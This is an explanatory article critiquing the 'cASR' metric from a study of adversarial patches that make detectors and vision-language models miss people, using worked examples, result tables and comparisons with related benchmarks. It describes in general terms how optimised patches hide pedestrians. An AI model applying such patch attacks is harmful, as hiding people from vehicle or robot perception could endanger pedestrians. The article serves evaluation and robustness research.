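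They tested six detectors and five compact vision-language models that output box coordinates as text. They optimised a separate patch for each of the eleven models, with full access to the model, on 1,324 photographs. The main test used 331 other photographs from the same three collections: 155 from COCO, 135 from Pascal VOC and 41 from a set of people in patterned T-shirts. A second test used the 999 Waymo street images, which played no part in the optimisation. Every image shows exactly one person.

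The patch is a square at the centre of the person's box, with sides half as long as the box's shorter side. For a box 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, the patch is 50 by 50 and covers an eighth of the box, so the head and limbs stay visible. The person counts as detected if any box the model returns has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the labelled box.

### One hundred images

Call an image a grey survivor if the model still finds the person under the grey patch. Then:

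cASR = grey survivors that fail under the adversarial patch ÷ all grey survivors

Suppose a model fails on 30 of 100 images with the grey patch and on 70 with the adversarial patch, including 42 on which it succeeded with the grey patch.

| | Found under adversarial patch | Failed under adversarial patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found under grey | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Failed under grey | 2 | 28 | 30 |
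| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The raw attack success rate is 70%. This includes 28 images on which the model also failed with a plain grey patch, so the pattern may have made no difference in those cases.

Subtracting the grey failure rate gives 70 − 30 = 40 points, although the pattern caused failures in 42 images that survived the grey patch. The difference is two lower because the model failed in two images under grey but found the person under the adversarial patch (42 − 2 = 40). Such recoveries may mean little, since a box's IoU only has to rise from 0.49 to 0.51 to produce one.

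cASR ignores the two recoveries and divides the 42 by the 70 survivors, which gives 60%. Most of the gap between 40 and 60 comes from the denominator, because 40 ÷ 70 is already 57%.

An older measure has the same numerator but divides by all images. In *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch*, Wang and Wang (2023) attacked image classifiers with patches that start as an ordinary picture and stay close to it. They count a success only if the classifier is right with the original picture in place and wrong with the altered one. In the example, this measure gives 42%.

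Other papers use the clean image as the baseline instead. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) counts only images that a classifier gets right with no patch, and the "attack gain" in *AdvScene* subtracts the failure rate with no patch. Both methods remove errors the model already made without a patch, but not the effect of covering part of the image. If the model in the example failed on 8 images with nothing added, its attack gain would be 62 points, and a plain grey square would account for 22 of them.

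The 60% is how often the pattern hides people whom the model could still find behind a blank square. The 70% is the relevant figure for how often a person wearing the patch would go undetected.

### Omission, substitution and displacement

Liang and colleagues sort the failures among grey survivors into three types, whose rates add up to the cASR:

- omission, if the model returns no valid box
- substitution, if it returns a box that has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the patch
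- displacement, if it returns a box that reaches 0.5 with neither the person nor the patch

The table shows four of the eleven models. YOLO11s is a small detector with a fixed list of classes, GDINO-Base is a detector that accepts any class name, and the other two are vision-language models.

| Model | Images | cASR | Omission | Substitution | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Main test | 78.3% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
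| YOLO11s | Waymo | 86.1% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| GDINO-Base | Main test | 54.9% | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| GDINO-Base | Waymo | 40.2% | 1.4% | 18.0% | 20.9% |
| InternVL3-2B | Main test | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | Waymo | 35.4% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Main test | 20.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Waymo | 39.7% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 38.8% |

Liang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how each model produces its output. YOLO11s discards any box below its confidence threshold, so a patch that lowers the confidence enough removes the box. InternVL3-2B begins its answer with a special token that announces a box, and it produces no box if the patch makes that token unlikely. Qwen3-VL-2B writes coordinates as ordinary text whether or not it detects the person, so the patch can only move the box.

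The five vision-language models in the main test fit this account, but they differ in many ways besides output format. Prompt wording also matters. MiniCPM-V 4.6, which writes coordinates as text, returned no box for 0.7% of surviving images under the original prompt and for 7% to 9% under three rewordings.

Omissions made up a much smaller share of some models' failures on Waymo's street images than in the main test. The share fell from 98% to 13% for InternVL3-2B and from 54% to about 3% for GDINO-Base, while it stayed close to 95% for YOLO11s. InternVL3-2B's cASR also fell, but most of its remaining failures were misplaced boxes, which Liang and colleagues consider worse than missing ones.

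That ranking assumes that the system using the output has other evidence that a person is present, and so can detect a missing box. Every test image contains a person, so an empty output is always wrong there, but on a real road it is often right, and a car that receives no box cannot distinguish a hidden pedestrian from an empty crossing. A missing box is easy to detect when there is other evidence of a person, for example when a robot has been instructed to hand someone a cup.

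Displacement also covers errors of very different severity. A box around only the head and chest can count as displaced even though it lies entirely on the person. On the 100-by-200 person, a 75-by-75 box centred on the patch has an IoU of 0.44 with the patch, so it counts as displaced, although the patch plainly attracted it. A box on a lamp post across the street is also counted as displaced. The distance between the box and the person would distinguish these cases.

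### Tight boxes and the grey square

Liang and colleagues say that the grey square by itself hurts models that draw tight boxes most, so a benchmark that reports raw ASR penalises them for that tightness.

If a model follows visible outlines closely, its box might end at the upper edge of the patch. For the 100-by-200 person, that box would be 100 by 75, with an IoU of 0.375, and the model would fail. A model that draws a rough 140-by-240 box around the whole figure has an IoU of 0.60 with or without the patch, and passes.

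Suppose a grey patch makes the precise model fail on 30 of 100 images and the rough model fail on 5. Suppose also that those images fail under the adversarial patch, and that its pattern causes failures on 20% of the remaining images for each model. Raw ASR is then 30 + 14 = 44% for the precise model and 5 + 19 = 24% for the rough one. The cASR is 20% for both, which is a better comparison of the pattern's effect.

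The link with precision could also be the reverse, because a rough box starts closer to the IoU cut-off. If covering the chest moves each box down by 60 pixels, a box that had fitted the person exactly still passes with an IoU of 0.54, but the rough box fails with an IoU of 0.43.

To settle this, a tester would need each model's failure rate under the grey patch and its average IoU on clean images. Liang and colleagues publish neither, but readers can work out the number of grey-patch failures for some models. For those models, the rounded rates for the whole test and its three collections are consistent with only one number of surviving images. For Qwen3-VL-2B that number is 268 of 331, with 4 substitutions and 50 displacements. For PaliGemma 2-3B, another vision-language model, it is 324.

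| Model | Found with no patch | Found under grey | Survivors that failed under the adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 323 | 268 | 54 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 319 | 324 | 179 |

The grey-square control was worth including. The two models did almost equally well on clean images, but the square made Qwen3-VL-2B fail on 55 more images and the other model on none. The optimised pattern then caused about as many further failures among the images Qwen3-VL-2B still got right. The model's raw ASR must lie between 16% and 35%, depending on how many of the 63 images it failed with the grey square it also failed with the adversarial patch.

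These counts do not show that tightness is the reason, and the Waymo results are some evidence against it. MiniCPM-V 4.6 had the second-lowest clean accuracy of the eleven models on Waymo, yet it found 510 pedestrians with no patch and only 366 under grey, a loss of more than a quarter. Accuracy at an IoU of 0.5 is not the same as tightness, but a model whose boxes barely pass that threshold could just as plausibly lose many detections.

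### A cut-off of 0.9

When Liang and colleagues raised the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.9, Qwen3-VL-2B's cASR rose from 20.1% to 95.6%, although the model still omitted no boxes. InternVL3-2B's cASR rose only from 57.7% to 62.8%, because its missing boxes already counted as failures at 0.5.

A cut-off of 0.9 is very strict. On the 100-by-200 person, a box of exactly the right size fails if it is placed 11 pixels too high or too low. So even with the 95.6% result, the detector could still be placing boxes on almost everyone.

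The survivors also appear to be a different set of images. A rate of 95.6% is impossible with 268 survivors, because 256 failures would give 95.5% and 257 would give 95.9%. The survivors were presumably selected again at the stricter cut-off, as the formula requires, so there must be fewer of them. Many probably scored just above 0.9, and any small disturbance, including a second harmless square of another colour, could push those below it.

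### Different survivors for each model

Scoring only the images that survive the grey patch gives each model its own set of images, much as filtering out objects under a corner patch gave each class its own set. In the main test the sets overlap heavily. On Waymo, InternVL3-2B has 305 survivors out of 999 and MiniCPM-V 4.6 has 366, but a model that finds nine in ten pedestrians could have two or three times as many.

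The images that survive the grey patch are the easier ones, presumably those with larger and clearer pedestrians, and the weaker the model, the easier its surviving images are. If a clear view of someone's head and legs helps a model withstand the adversarial pattern, weak models will look more robust than they are. Scoring every model on only the images that survive for all eleven would remove this problem, but it would leave at most 305 images and perhaps far fewer.

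A model can have a low cASR and still perform poorly. Liang and colleagues call MiniCPM-V 4.6 the most robust model overall because of its 9.2% cASR in the main test, and its 9.6% on Waymo is also among the lowest. But on Waymo it missed the pedestrian in 633 of 999 images under the grey square. The 9.6% represents 35 further failures among the remaining 366 images.

InternVL3-2B found 276 Waymo pedestrians with no patch and 305 with a grey square on their chests, so at least 29 survivors are people it misses when nothing is added. White paper had a similar effect on the vase at close range. If the model misses one of these pedestrians again with the adversarial patch, that miss may be its usual error. Liang and colleagues write that no failure in their cASR results is attributable to baseline localisation, but this does not hold for these pedestrians.

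If there are exactly 29 such images, requiring success both with no patch and under grey would put InternVL3-2B's cASR between 29% and 39%, compared with the published 35.4%. The extra condition requires no further scoring, because the clean images have already been scored.

Extreme rates are also easier to reach when few images survive. YOLO11s has a cASR of 100% on the T-shirt photographs, but there are only 41 of them. *InfraPatch* (2026), which attacks vision-language models on infrared images, prints the number of images that passed its filter next to each success rate.

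### One grey square for every harmless cover

The grey square's own cASR is zero by construction, because the measure excludes every image on which the grey square makes the detector fail. Another harmless cover could still score above zero, because the images on which grey, white and noise squares cause failures are not all the same, even when the number of failures is equal.

Suppose a white square also causes failures in 30 of the 100 images in the example, 22 of which failed under grey. The other 8 survived grey, so the white square has a cASR of 8 ÷ 70, or 11%, without any optimisation. This baseline is small next to the adversarial patch's 60%, but it exceeds MiniCPM-V 4.6's 9.2%, which would leave no effect to attribute to the pattern. Liang and colleagues report no second control, so the actual baseline is unknown.

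The effect of a plain patch may well differ between prompts. With the adversarial patch unchanged, MiniCPM-V 4.6's cASR was 9.2% under the prompt used to optimise the patch and between 19.7% and 42.7% under the three rewordings. InternVL3-2B's cASR fell from 57.7% to as little as 28.0% when the prompt was reworded, as expected for a patch optimised with the original prompt. MiniCPM-V 4.6 may place its boxes less steadily under reworded prompts, in which case a white square would also raise the rate.

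For some models, a grey patch may be the wrong kind of control. Liang and colleagues observe that patches optimised against vision-language models contain shapes resembling text. These models are trained to read, so a card with a few ordinary printed words might distract them too, and a comparison with a grey patch cannot rule that out.

An unoptimised picture can do more harm than an optimised patch. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) tested π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images, with an optimised patch and with a plain picture of a robot gripper. In the milder of two settings, the robot completed 46.8% of its tasks with the patch in view and 30.4% with the gripper picture. In the harsher setting, it completed 26.0% and 4.4%, respectively. A grey square would presumably have done much less harm than the gripper picture, so a tester who compared the patch only with grey would have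 credited the optimisation with an effect that an ordinary photograph can exceed.

### Boxes beside the person

cASR asks only whether some box lands on the person. If GDINO-Base finds the person and also draws five false "person" boxes, one of them on the patch, the image counts as a complete failure for the attacker. For anyone who counts boxes on the patch as an attack in themselves, it would be a success.

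The rule also favours detectors over the vision-language models, which return only one box. A detector can box both the person and the patch without penalty, so its substitution rate understates how often it labels the patch as a person.

GDINO-Base's cASR depends heavily on the confidence threshold. It is 3.6% at a threshold of 0.1, 54.9% at the usual 0.3 and 77.4% at 0.4. Nearly everyone the detector lost at 0.3 therefore seems to have had a well-placed box with a confidence between 0.1 and 0.3. cASR does not count the false boxes that a lower threshold would add to both patched and unpatched images, so an operator who relied on cASR alone would lower the threshold to 0.1. Counting the false boxes per image under each patch would measure this effect.

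### Pasted patches only

All the patches in this test were digital. Liang and colleagues varied the angle by up to 20 degrees and the brightness by up to 10% while optimising the patches, and favoured printable colours, but they printed nothing. They use "physical" to describe the kind of attack they have in mind.

Pasting makes the comparison between grey and adversarial patches exact, but the patch is unrealistic because the program adds a flat square that faces the camera even if the person has turned sideways. *AdvScene* measured how much this can change a success rate, using an image classifier and printed patches on seven objects, such as road signs and books, photographed from many positions. Over all positions, the printed patches succeeded in 45.26% of images, while flat overlays of the same patches, stretched to fit each view, gave a predicted success rate of 51.72%.

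The overall figures are close because large errors cancelled out. Within a metre and at more than 45 degrees to the side, the figure predicted from the overlays was 59.85%, but the figure measured with printed patches was 0.19%. Within a metre and nearly head-on, the prediction was 50.02% and the measured figure was 62.57%. Scoring only the images that survive a pasted grey square would not correct either error, because the square faces the camera, as the overlays do.
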